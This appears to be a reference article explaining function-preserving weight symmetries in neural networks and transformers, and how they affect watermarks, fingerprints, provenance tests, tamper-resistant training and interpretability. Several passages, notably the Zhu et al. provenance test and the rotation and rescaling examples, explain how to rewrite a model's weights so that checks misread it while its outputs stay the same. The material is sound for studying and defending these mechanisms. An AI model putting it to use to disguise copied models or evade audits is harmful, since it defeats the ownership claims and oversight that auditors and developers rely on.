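# Function-preserving weight symmetries and weight-level AI safety mechanisms

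## Mechanisms that read or rely on a model's weights

A function-preserving transformation, or weight symmetry, changes a neural network's weights without changing its output for any input. These transformations matter for AI safety because some safeguards and ownership checks read the weights or depend on their particular values, rather than testing the model's behavior. Someone can supply a model that behaves exactly like the original but registers as a different model under such a check.

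### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network passes data through a sequence of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between neurons. A neuron's output for a particular input is its activation, which changes with the input while the weights stay fixed as the model runs.

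A training algorithm sets a network's weights by running the network on examples and, whenever the network errs, adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning is further training on extra data, usually to adapt a finished model to some purpose. Nobody picks the individual weights or decides which neuron in a layer does which job.

Reordering a network's neurons can change its weight file without changing its output, as a very small network shows. The network has one input, x, and two neurons that compute 2x and x − 1, with a fixed function that replaces negative results with zero. The output is three times the first neuron's activation plus five times the second's. For x = 2, the activations are 4 and 1, so the output is 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17. If the neurons are stored in the opposite order, each with its own weights and bias, the output is 5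 × 1 + 3 × 4, which is still 17. The same holds for any other x, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But a program that reads the first weight in the file now gets 1 instead of 2.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and to Chen and colleagues in 1993. Reordering is only one of several changes that preserve a network's function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent when they produce the same output for every input in their domain, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the space of possible weight settings as divided into classes, each containing many settings that compute the same function. A weight file therefore fixes both a function and an arbitrary choice of coordinates, meaning the order, scale and basis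 in which the file records the network's internal quantities.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Developers of such models mostly keep the training code and data private, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". Companies with closed models keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an app or an API, an interface for other programs. Some let customers fine-tune the model through the API without seeing its weights. The report puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

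Developers cannot recall model weights once they have released them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by contrasting two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic. OpenAI has no way to recall copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

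A downloaded copy of a model also lacks the safeguards that the developer ran around the original. A company that serves its own model can screen requests, filter answers and close accounts, but a person who runs a private copy can leave the filter out. The copy contains only the weights, so a developer who wants it to include a safeguard or a proof of ownership has to put that in the weights or find it there already. A weight-level mechanism is a safety or ownership measure that reads the stored weights or depends on their particular values. The term excludes tests that only put questions to the model and compare the answers.

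Developers of closed models also have reason to care, because weights leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business customer. They also describe a dispute from the same year over an openly released model. The team behind Llama3-V had built it from another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without credit, and withdrew Llama3-V after people noticed.

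### Five uses of the weights

A watermark is a message that a developer writes into a model to read back later from a suspected copy. Some watermarks are unusual behaviours that a secret prompt triggers, and others are patterns in the weights, such as faint noise added across the whole file. Watermarks protect the developer's claim to a model that someone else has copied or passed off as new.

A fingerprint serves much the same purpose, but it is a trait that the model already has, so it can work on models whose makers never planned for it. A provenance test decides, often from such traits, whether one model derives from another. That helps a developer enforce a licence, and it helps an auditor trace where a risky model has gone. (Usage varies: Xu and colleagues count watermarks on the model itself as fingerprints too, though they note that the word used to cover only traits that nobody had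 planted.)

Some training methods try to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, so that further training cannot easily restore dangerous abilities or remove the model's refusals. This is meant to protect the public once nobody supervises what people do with the model. These methods have had modest success. Papers that propose defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of harmful examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best defence withstood several hundred training steps when other teams attacked it.

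A company may want to let others use its model on machines it does not control, such as a customer's phone or a rented server, without letting the machines' owners copy it. The company can keep some layers on its own computers, tie the model to secure chips, or hand over the weights in a secretly rearranged form. It is unclear how well these methods work for large models. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model.

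Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, for instance by finding a neuron that is active whenever a text is about a certain subject. It is meant to let developers and auditors notice danger before it reaches the output. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's internal computations among the places where developers can watch for early signs of unsafe behaviour. Interpretability relies on the model's weights because a claim about "neuron 512" refers to a specific position in the weight file.

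Developers of open models have so far reported little use of these mechanisms. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training or provenance techniques. Developers may use such techniques without documenting them, and keeping quiet about a secret watermark would make sense.

### Who can change the weights, and when

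How much a weight-level mechanism is worth depends on who can touch the weights before it comes into play.

Sometimes nobody has the opportunity to tamper with the weights after training. For example, a provider may train a model, keep the file on its own machines, and then check it to confirm which earlier version the model was derived from. The provider has to worry about mistakes and poor records, but not about an opponent rewriting the file to falsify the result.

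A customer of a fine-tuning API can change the model's weights only indirectly. The customer sends examples and the provider runs the training, as OpenAI has offered for GPT-5. Bad examples can do real damage, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies in which fine-tuning undid a model's safeguards used such APIs. But the customer never has the weights file, and every change to the weights passes through the provider's training algorithm. The customer has no practical way to make that algorithm reorder the neurons in a way the customer chooses.

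Anyone who holds a model's weight file can change the numbers in it in any way a computer allows. That includes people who download an open-weight model, people who obtain a leaked one, and a firm that submits a model to an auditor and would prefer a particular finding. A mechanism that checks the weights is exposed to such changes if one of these holders has the file before the check. Where there is no check, such as with resistance to harmful fine-tuning, the holder can rewrite the weights before starting the further training.

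### One provenance test under all three conditions

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a provenance test that shows these differences clearly. The test checks whether two models started from separate random weights or share an origin, for example because one is a fine-tuned version of the other.

To test whether two models are related, Zhu and colleagues use the arbitrary order of neurons within a layer. Weights are random before training, and ordinary training algorithms treat all positions alike, so neuron 17 of one model has no particular correspondence to neuron 17 of an unrelated model. If one model descends from the other, the two neurons began as the same neuron, and they still resemble each other after a good deal of further training. The test pairs each neuron in a layer of one model with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairing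 that makes the weights most similar overall. It then measures how close that pairing comes to matching 1 with 1, 2 with 2, and so on. The result is a p-value, the probability of an agreement at least that close if the models were unrelated. Given the assumptions about training, this probability is exact.

The test works very well on files that nobody has rearranged. Zhu and colleagues ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and four of its known descendants, the p-value fell below the smallest number the software could represent, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. For Llama 2 and four unrelated models, it was between 0.16 and 0.60, which is no evidence of a relation. The test also linked the leaked Miqu to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Comparing outputs worked much less well. The next-word predictions of CodeLlama,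 a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. The weights are worth reading because they contain information about ancestry that is hard to get from behaviour.

A provider that checks its own training run can therefore rely on the test. The test should also work when customers supply the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning keeps the neurons in the same order. It still identified Llemma, one of the descendants in the study, after another 750 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 received.

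Suppose the person who made the descendant also holds the file and shuffles the neurons within each layer before anyone tests it. The model's answers do not change. The pairing step may still find every neuron's true counterpart, but the counterparts now sit at random positions, so the pairing looks like one between unrelated models and the p-value is unremarkable. Zhu and colleagues say their test is easy to fool in this way, and they built a different one to handle it, which does not give exact p-values.

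The failure affects only large p-values. If the developer's own model came from ordinary training, the guarantee against false alarms requires no assumptions about the other file, so a tiny p-value is strong evidence of common origin even when that file comes from a stranger. But a large p-value from a stranger's file isn't evidence of anything, so an auditor can't use the test to clear such a model of copying.

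A function-preserving transformation defeats a mechanism when it makes the mechanism give a wrong reading or lose its effect without changing the model's outputs. The shuffled descendant that passes for an unrelated model is an example of a wrong reading. A mechanism would lose its effect if rewriting a model's weights removed its resistance to harmful fine-tuning but left its answers unchanged. The unchanged outputs distinguish defeat from ordinary damage. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some weights) and quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) can also make some watermarks undetectable, but these operations change what the model computes and risk making it worse.

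## Permutations, rescalings and sign changes in simple networks

Shuffling the neurons was enough to defeat the provenance test of Zhu and colleagues, but it is only one of several ways to change a network's weights while keeping its function exactly the same. The other ways available depend mainly on the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted total. Networks with a single layer of hidden neurons, those between the input and the output, are enough to show how each kind works.

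### Symmetries, groups and orbits

Let θ stand for the full list of a network's weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on the input x. A transformation g turns θ into another list of the same length, gθ. It is a symmetry if

f(x; gθ) = f(x; θ) for every input x and every θ.

Because the definition covers every θ, a symmetry works on any network with the same architecture, whatever its trained weights. A person can therefore apply it without understanding the model or even running it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys several definitions of symmetry, of which this is the strictest.

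Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, every symmetry has an inverse that undoes it, and leaving the weights unchanged counts as a symmetry. A set of transformations with these properties is a group. The orbit of θ under a group of symmetries is the set of weight settings that the group's members can turn θ into. All the settings in an orbit compute the same function. Two settings in different orbits may also compute the same function, if the group omits some function-preserving change to the weights.

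### What each activation function permits

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of the matrix W₁ holds one hidden neuron's input weights, and b₁ holds the biases, the constants that the hidden neurons add to their weighted sums of inputs. The activation function σ is applied to each result separately. Each column of W₂ holds one hidden neuron's output weights, and b₂ holds the output biases.

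A permutation matrix P reorders the entries of a list, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ does not change the output. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains the key step, which is that σ(Pz) = Pσ(z) whenever σ applies the same function to each number. The network then computes W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, in which Pᵀ and P cancel.

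Rescaling asks more of the activation function. ReLU, a very common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its output weights by c cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule for a single neuron: input weights w, bias b and output weights a become cw, cb and a/c. A negative c does not work, because ReLU(−2) is 0 and not −ReLU(2). Each neuron can have its own factor, so by the count in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, a layer of d neurons has d! orderings and d free scaling factors. (The notation d! means d × (d − 1) × … × 1.)

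Tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, does not permit rescaling, since tanh(2z) is not a multiple of tanh(z). It does permit sign changes, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a neuron's input weights and bias reverses the sign of its activation, and reversing the signs of its output weights cancels that. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe a similar symmetry for the sigmoid function, where sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z) and the biases of the next layer must absorb the extra 1. For tanh, they count H! orderings and 2^H patterns of signs in a layer of H neurons, which comes to 3.7 billion equivalent settings for ten neurons.

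Permutations, positive rescalings under ReLU and sign flips under tanh are cases of a general rule that Zhao and colleagues set out. If the activation function σ satisfies σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z), applying a matrix g before σ has the same effect as applying a matrix ρ(g) after it. Multiplying the input weights and biases by g and the output weights by the inverse of ρ(g) then leaves the network's function unchanged. In these three cases, ρ(g) = g.

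In a linear network, which has no activation function, every invertible matrix satisfies the rule. For any invertible G,

W₂W₁x = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x.

This is a much larger group because G can mix neurons together. Each new hidden value may combine all the old ones, so the new network may have no neuron that corresponds to a single neuron in the old one. ReLU rules out most of these changes because ReLU(z₁ + z₂) generally differs from ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

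Purely linear networks are rare in practice, but larger models commonly contain pairs of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method, stores its change to a weight matrix as a product UV of two thin matrices, which equals (UG⁻¹)(GV) for any invertible matrix G. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more such pairs in their attention layers.

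### An example with two neurons

Take a ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons and no biases. The input weights are 2 and −1, and the output weights are 3 and 4, so

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x).

Then f(1) = 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6 and f(−1) = 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. A file that lists the input weights first would store the weights as (2, −1, 3, 4).

Swapping the neurons turns the list into (−1, 2, 4, 3). Multiplying the input weight of the neuron that used to come first by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 then gives (−1, 20, 4, 0.3). The new network gives f(1) = 0.3 × 20 = 6 and f(−1) = 4 × 1 = 4, as the old one did, and its output is also unchanged for every other x.

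The two files look much less alike when compared by cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The swap alone lowers the copy's similarity to the original from 1 to about 0.67. After the rescaling it is about −0.08, so by this measure the copy looks unrelated to its source.

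*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the order of the two steps matters, because a permutation changes which neuron sits in which position. Swapping the neurons first and then rescaling the one in first position would give (−10, 2, 0.4, 3) instead. That list computes the same function, so it lies in the same orbit. The factor 10 could have been any positive number, so the orbit contains a continuous range of lists. Throughout the orbit, one neuron has a positive input weight and the other a negative one, and the products of each neuron's input and output weights stay at 6 and −4.

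Real layers have far more orderings. The feedforward layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have 11,008 neurons each, and 11,008! is about 10^39,700. The model has 32 of these layers, and the numbers of orderings multiply, so the total has more than a million digits. (These equivalences are exact on paper. Computers round their results, so a rewritten model's outputs can differ from the original's in the last digits.)

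### Other changes that preserve some or all of the outputs

Making a network bigger can also preserve its function. In the example, a third neuron with an output weight of 0 would contribute nothing to the output, whatever its input weight. Splitting the first neuron into two copies, with output weights 1 and 2 in place of the single 3, would also leave the function unchanged. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists both options and a third, which is to add a neuron with a constant activation and offset it with the output bias. In a ReLU network, one can also add a whole layer. ReLU activations are never negative, so another ReLU layer that multiplies each of them by 1 passes them on unchanged.

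Enlarging changes preserve the network's function exactly, but they are not symmetries in the sense defined above because they lengthen the list of weights. An auditor can detect them from the matrix dimensions, but they can still do harm. Researchers have used idle neurons to attack watermarks, and a program written for matrices of a certain size may fail outright on a larger file.

Some changes preserve the outputs only on particular data. For the input x = 1 in the example, the second neuron is inactive, so its output weight could be 7 instead of 4 and f(1) would still be 6. But f(−1) would rise from 4 to 7. Zhao and colleagues call a group of changes a data-dependent symmetry if it preserves the outputs on a chosen set of inputs. They also define a weaker kind that preserves only an average over a distribution of data. Neither kind produces a copy that behaves like the original on every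 input, though a test limited to the chosen inputs would not detect the difference.

Two networks can also behave alike without being related by an exact symmetry. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) note in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights end up far apart in weight space but express similar functions. Reordering the neurons can bring such networks closer together, but it doesn't make them identical. Provenance checks must distinguish these networks from copies, because two developers can train similar models independently.

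### Whether the known symmetries are the only ones

Permuting or rescaling neurons can't defeat a safeguard that ignores their order and scale. If other exact symmetries exist, someone could still use them against it. In 1990 Hecht-Nielsen asked whether the obvious symmetries explain every case where two weight settings compute the same function.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other, provided that neither network has a removable neuron. Farrugia-Roberts shows that a network with one input has a removable neuron exactly when some neuron has an input or output weight of zero, or two neurons have input weights and biases that are equal or negatives of each other. Random weights almost never meet these conditions, but training may favour networks with redundant parts.

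In 1993, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extended the result to tanh networks with several hidden layers. The theorem requires, among other things, that no weight is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. The same year, in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen showed that permutations and sign flips generate all the analytic symmetries that apply to every tanh network at once.

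The weights of a tanh network with a removable neuron can change in many more ways without changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts proved that a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent settings of such a network, and that the function stays the same along the whole path. If at least half the neurons are unnecessary, seven segments are enough.

ReLU networks have symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs, so if its input weights and bias are all negative, it is never active, and small changes to those weights have no effect. If two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active for the same input, the weight between them is also free to vary. In other cases, a later layer removes differences between inputs that earlier layers preserved, or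 a layer's activations lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, so different neurons in the next layer could respond to them identically.

Unlike a permutation, a hidden symmetry depends on the network's particular weights. No single method works on every network, so anyone who wanted to exploit a hidden symmetry would first have to find it in the specific model.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by measuring functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. This dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, and it reaches that maximum if the only continuous freedom is one scaling factor per hidden neuron. They drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures and counted how many reached the maximum. With four layers, the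 share was 25% at a width of 5 neurons, 48% at 10 and 66% at 15. With six layers, it was 1%, 3% and 5% at the same widths. Their method can underestimate the dimension, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were also tiny and untrained, so these figures are weak evidence about trained networks thousands of neurons wide.

It was unclear for some time whether every architecture has any weight settings without hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in its input layer and in each hidden layer has a whole region of such settings. They also constructed regions where no neuron can be removed but some weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. Trimming a ReLU network to its smallest size therefore doesn't guarantee that permutation and rescaling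 are its only symmetries.

A complete list for ReLU networks now exists, though it takes an unusual form. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, translated networks into formulas of a logic in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In this logic "x and y" has the value ReLU(x + y − 1), so one neuron can compute it. They proved that two ReLU networks compute the same function on a bounded box of inputs exactly when a finite number of steps, each using an axiom of the logic, turns one formula into the other. (The theorem excludes certain degenerate networks, and networks with real-valued weights need some additional axioms.)

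Some of the axioms correspond to familiar symmetries. The axiom that "x or y" equals "y or x" permits swapping two neurons. Others correspond to what Zhang and Bölcskei call deep symmetries, which rearrange three or more layers at once and which no series of single-layer changes can reproduce. One of these axioms reflects the fact that the larger of x and y can be written as either y + ReLU(x − y) or x + ReLU(y − x). The proof covers networks of different shapes, so it also covers changes that enlarge a network. It applies to plain ReLU networks but not to transformers.

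For other architectures, researchers have mostly derived symmetries by hand. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. The researchers trained a small auxiliary network to generate changes to a model's weights, and penalised changes that altered the outputs on a given batch of inputs, failed to combine as members of a group should, or barely moved the weights. The method recovered the known symmetries of small linear and ReLU networks. It also found new symmetries, but these depended on the data.

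The new symmetries protect a network's outputs on k inputs by changing the input weights of one neuron and adjusting the output weights of k others to compensate. In a small sigmoid network, the learned change altered the affected weights by a median of 12% and left the output on the chosen input almost unchanged, but outputs on fresh inputs changed much more. The researchers then applied the method to one layer of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, to protect its outputs on a single 16-token passage. The selected weights changed by only 0.069%, and the protected outputs changed about 129 times less than after a random weight change of similar size.

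None of the newly found changes would preserve a model's behavior on every input. But the search doesn't rule out further exact symmetries, and Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether symmetries exist, and how many, in most architectures other than tanh and ReLU networks.

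## The symmetries of transformers

Transformers contain layers like those of a simple network, where neurons can be reordered and sometimes rescaled without changing the function the model computes. Other parts of a transformer allow much larger changes of this kind.

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector of d numbers for each one, with d = 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, then alternate with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Before each block, a normalisation layer rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size. The block processes this copy and adds the result to the original vector, which is called the residual stream. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Papers on transformers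 usually write vectors as rows, so a matrix W turns x into xW. A neuron's input weights then form a column and its output weights a row.

### Feed-forward layers

Llama and many other recent models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = [Swish(xW_gate) ⊙ (xW_up)] W_down.

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each neuron has one column in W_gate, one column in W_up and one row in W_down. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's function as long as these columns and rows are all reordered in the same way.

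The branch through W_up has no activation function, so multiplying a neuron's column of W_up by c and dividing its row of W_down by c leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists this rescaling for positive c, but negative factors also work because the branch is linear. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 352,256 of these independent factors, one for each feed-forward neuron.

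The gate cannot be rescaled this way. Swish(1) is about 0.73 and Swish(2) is about 1.76, more than double, so no change to W_down can undo a rescaled gate for every input. GELU, the activation function in many older transformers, also doesn't scale in proportion to its input. A plain feed-forward layer with GELU therefore allows only permutations, while one with ReLU also allows positive rescaling.

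Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward layer with many, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. A small matrix, the router, computes a score for each expert, and the layer adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring experts, weighted according to their scores. Reordering the experts and their router weights together leaves the layer's output unchanged. Each expert also has its own neuron permutation and rescaling symmetries.

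Many routers compute the weighting with softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same vector to every expert's router weights shifts all the scores equally, so it has no effect either. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) gives a group of transformations that accounts for all the symmetries of the gating mechanism.

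### Attention

An attention layer runs several heads side by side and adds up their results. If X has one row per token, each head computes

softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d_h) XW_V W_O.

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V map each token to a query, a key and a value, each with d_h numbers. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, the head averages the values with those weights, and W_O maps the average back to the residual stream.

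Queries and keys affect the output only through their product. For any invertible d_h × d_h matrix C, W_QC can therefore replace W_Q if W_KC⁻ᵀ replaces W_K, where C⁻ᵀ is the transpose of C's inverse:

XW_QC(XW_KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = XW_QCC⁻¹W_KᵀXᵀ = XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ.

With d_h = 2, the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 1) give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If C has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (2, 3), the key becomes (2, 1), and the score is still 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7.

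Values and output weights have the same freedom. For any invertible matrix D, W_VD and D⁻¹W_O have the same product as W_V and W_O. In Llama 2, d_h is 128, so C and D each have 16,384 free entries, compared with one scaling factor for a neuron. (Some fingerprints avoid the problem by comparing products such as W_QW_Kᵀ, in which C cancels.)

Reordering the heads also preserves the layer's function, since the layer only adds up their results. If the queries, keys and values have biases, these must change along with the matrices. A key bias is redundant in the formula above because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output.

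The list is complete for this basic form of attention. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem about attention layers without biases. When all the matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer share the same product W_QW_Kᵀ, two such layers compute the same function only if a head permutation and invertible matrices C and D turn one into the other. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions.

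### Rotary encoding, shared keys and normalised queries

The basic formula contains nothing about word order. The original transformer added a vector for each position to the input, which leaves the symmetries of attention as they were. Most recent models use rotary position encoding instead. It divides the d_h coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n becomes

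q R_(m−n) kᵀ,

where R_(m−n) is a matrix of such rotations and depends only on the distance between the tokens.

The rotation R is now between C and C⁻¹, so the two cancel only if C commutes with R, meaning that CR = RC, at every distance. The earlier C does not commute with R at a distance where the pair turns by 90 degrees. R then has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and transforming the query and key changes their score from 1 to 4.

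*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses function-preserving changes to mark copies of a model, and it identifies a family of matrices C that still works. Each matrix is built from 2 × 2 blocks with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), one block per pair of coordinates, which rotate and scale the pairs. Tran and colleagues have since proved that no other choice of C works, under conditions like those for basic attention. With 128 coordinates per head, the query–key part goes from 16,384 free numbers to 128. Coordinates inside a head can no longer be reordered freely, because each pair rotates with position at its own speed. The value–output part keeps all its free numbers, since positions affect only the scores.

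Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. The shared W_K must compensate for the changes to every W_Q in the group, so all the query heads in a group must use the same C. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves this for full-rank weights, and proves that they must also use the same D. With 64 query heads in 8 groups, a layer has 8 free choices of C and 8 of D, instead of 64 of each. Permuting the query heads within a group, or permuting whole groups, still preserves the function.

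Some models also divide each query and key by its own size before computing the scores. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) explains that this keeps the scores from growing with the queries and keys, which can destabilise large training runs. In the form described by *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), a query becomes

q̂ = (q / RMS(q)) ⊙ γ_q,

where RMS is the root mean square of its entries. The gains γ_q are learned factors, one per coordinate, which the heads of a layer commonly share. Keys get the same treatment with their own gains γ_k.

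Query-key normalisation rules out most of the symmetries that rotary encoding left. Scaling one pair of coordinates relative to another would change the RMS by a factor that varies from token to token. Rotating a pair preserves the RMS, but each gain then multiplies a mixture of the pair's two coordinates. If the model normalises before the rotary step, a pair can therefore rotate by any angle only when γ_q has equal gains for its two coordinates and γ_k does too. If either has unequal gains, and the gains are held fixed, generally only a half turn remains, which reverses the signs of both coordinates in the query and the key.

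As Kim says, normalising queries and keys removes the free scale between those vectors, but it also adds some freedom to the weights. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that dividing by the RMS cancels any positive factor on the weights, so a head's W_Q can double while W_K stays the same. The cancellation is very slightly off because implementations add a tiny constant inside the RMS. Multiplying a pair's two entries in the gain γ_q by a positive factor and dividing the same entries in γ_k by that factor also leaves the attention scores unchanged.

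### The residual stream

Every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so any permutation of the stream's d coordinates must be applied throughout the model. In every standard transformer, the outputs do not change if the same permutation is applied to the columns of the embedding matrix, the normalisation gains, the rows of every matrix that reads the stream and the columns of every matrix that writes to it.

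Most recent models normalise the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its RMS and multiplies coordinate j by a learned gain g_j. Multiplying g_j by any nonzero α_j and dividing row j of the next matrices by α_j leaves the model's function unchanged. The next matrices are W_Q, W_K and W_V before an attention block, W_gate and W_up before a gated feed-forward block, and the unembedding at the end. If a mixture-of-experts router takes the same vector as input, row j of its weight matrix must also be divided by α_j.

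A much larger symmetry appears once the gains are out of the way. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any rotation of the stream then leaves the output unchanged. A rotation here means an orthogonal matrix Q, one with QQᵀ = I, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) points out that the word also covers reflections. Multiplying each gain into the corresponding row of the next matrices sets all the gains to 1. The weights then change as follows:

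- embedding: W_E → W_EQ
- every matrix that reads the stream: W_in → QᵀW_in
- every matrix that writes to it: W_out → W_outQ, with any output bias b → bQ
- unembedding: W_U → QᵀW_U

After the rotation, the stream holds xQ where it used to hold x. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so normalising xQ gives the normalised x times Q. The next matrix begins with Qᵀ, which cancels Q, so the block computes the same z as before. This result is added to the stream as zQ, giving (x + z)Q. The same thing happens in every block, until the Qᵀ in the unembedding removes the rotation.

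The gains must be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices before the rotation, because they multiply individual coordinates and the rotation makes each coordinate a mixture of the old ones. This mixing is also a problem for interpretability claims about single coordinates. Some models use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, and they need two separate matrices after the folding if the final gains were not all equal. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive constant also preserves the function, because RMSNorm cancels the constant, but stretching the stream more in one direction than in another does not, because the RMS would change by different amounts for different vectors. For d = 4,096, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters.

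LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, needs an extra step because it first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. For example, subtracting the average from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), but if a 45-degree rotation first turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), subtracting the average leaves (0.71, −0.71).

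Ashkboos and colleagues move LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the weights. They multiply the embedding and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by M = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of ones, so that the stream always has a mean of zero. Once the gains and offsets are merged into the next matrices, LayerNorm is equivalent to RMSNorm, and any rotation of the stream can preserve the model's function. But the converted model must use RMSNorm, so the conversion is not a symmetry of the original architecture. A model that keeps LayerNorm still allows every rotation that preserves the direction of 1, provided its gains and offsets are first merged into the next matrices.

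Using a different rotation for each block would also require more than a change to the existing weights. The stream would have to change basis between blocks, which takes an extra d × d matrix in the connection that carries it past each block. SliceGPT adds these matrices. It chooses the rotations so that the least important directions end up in the last coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. Only the deletion changes the function the model computes. Removing up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks.

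*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotation to prepare models for 4-bit storage and computation. A few coordinates of the residual stream hold very large values, which makes it hard to round all the coordinates on a common scale. A random rotation spreads those values out. Rewriting the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took five minutes on a single graphics processor, so function-preserving changes take little computation even for large models. The method also rotates activations inside the feed-forward layer, as well as queries and keys after the rotary step. Changing the stored weights alone cannot do this, so QuaRot adds those rotations to the program that runs the model.

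### Low-rank adapters

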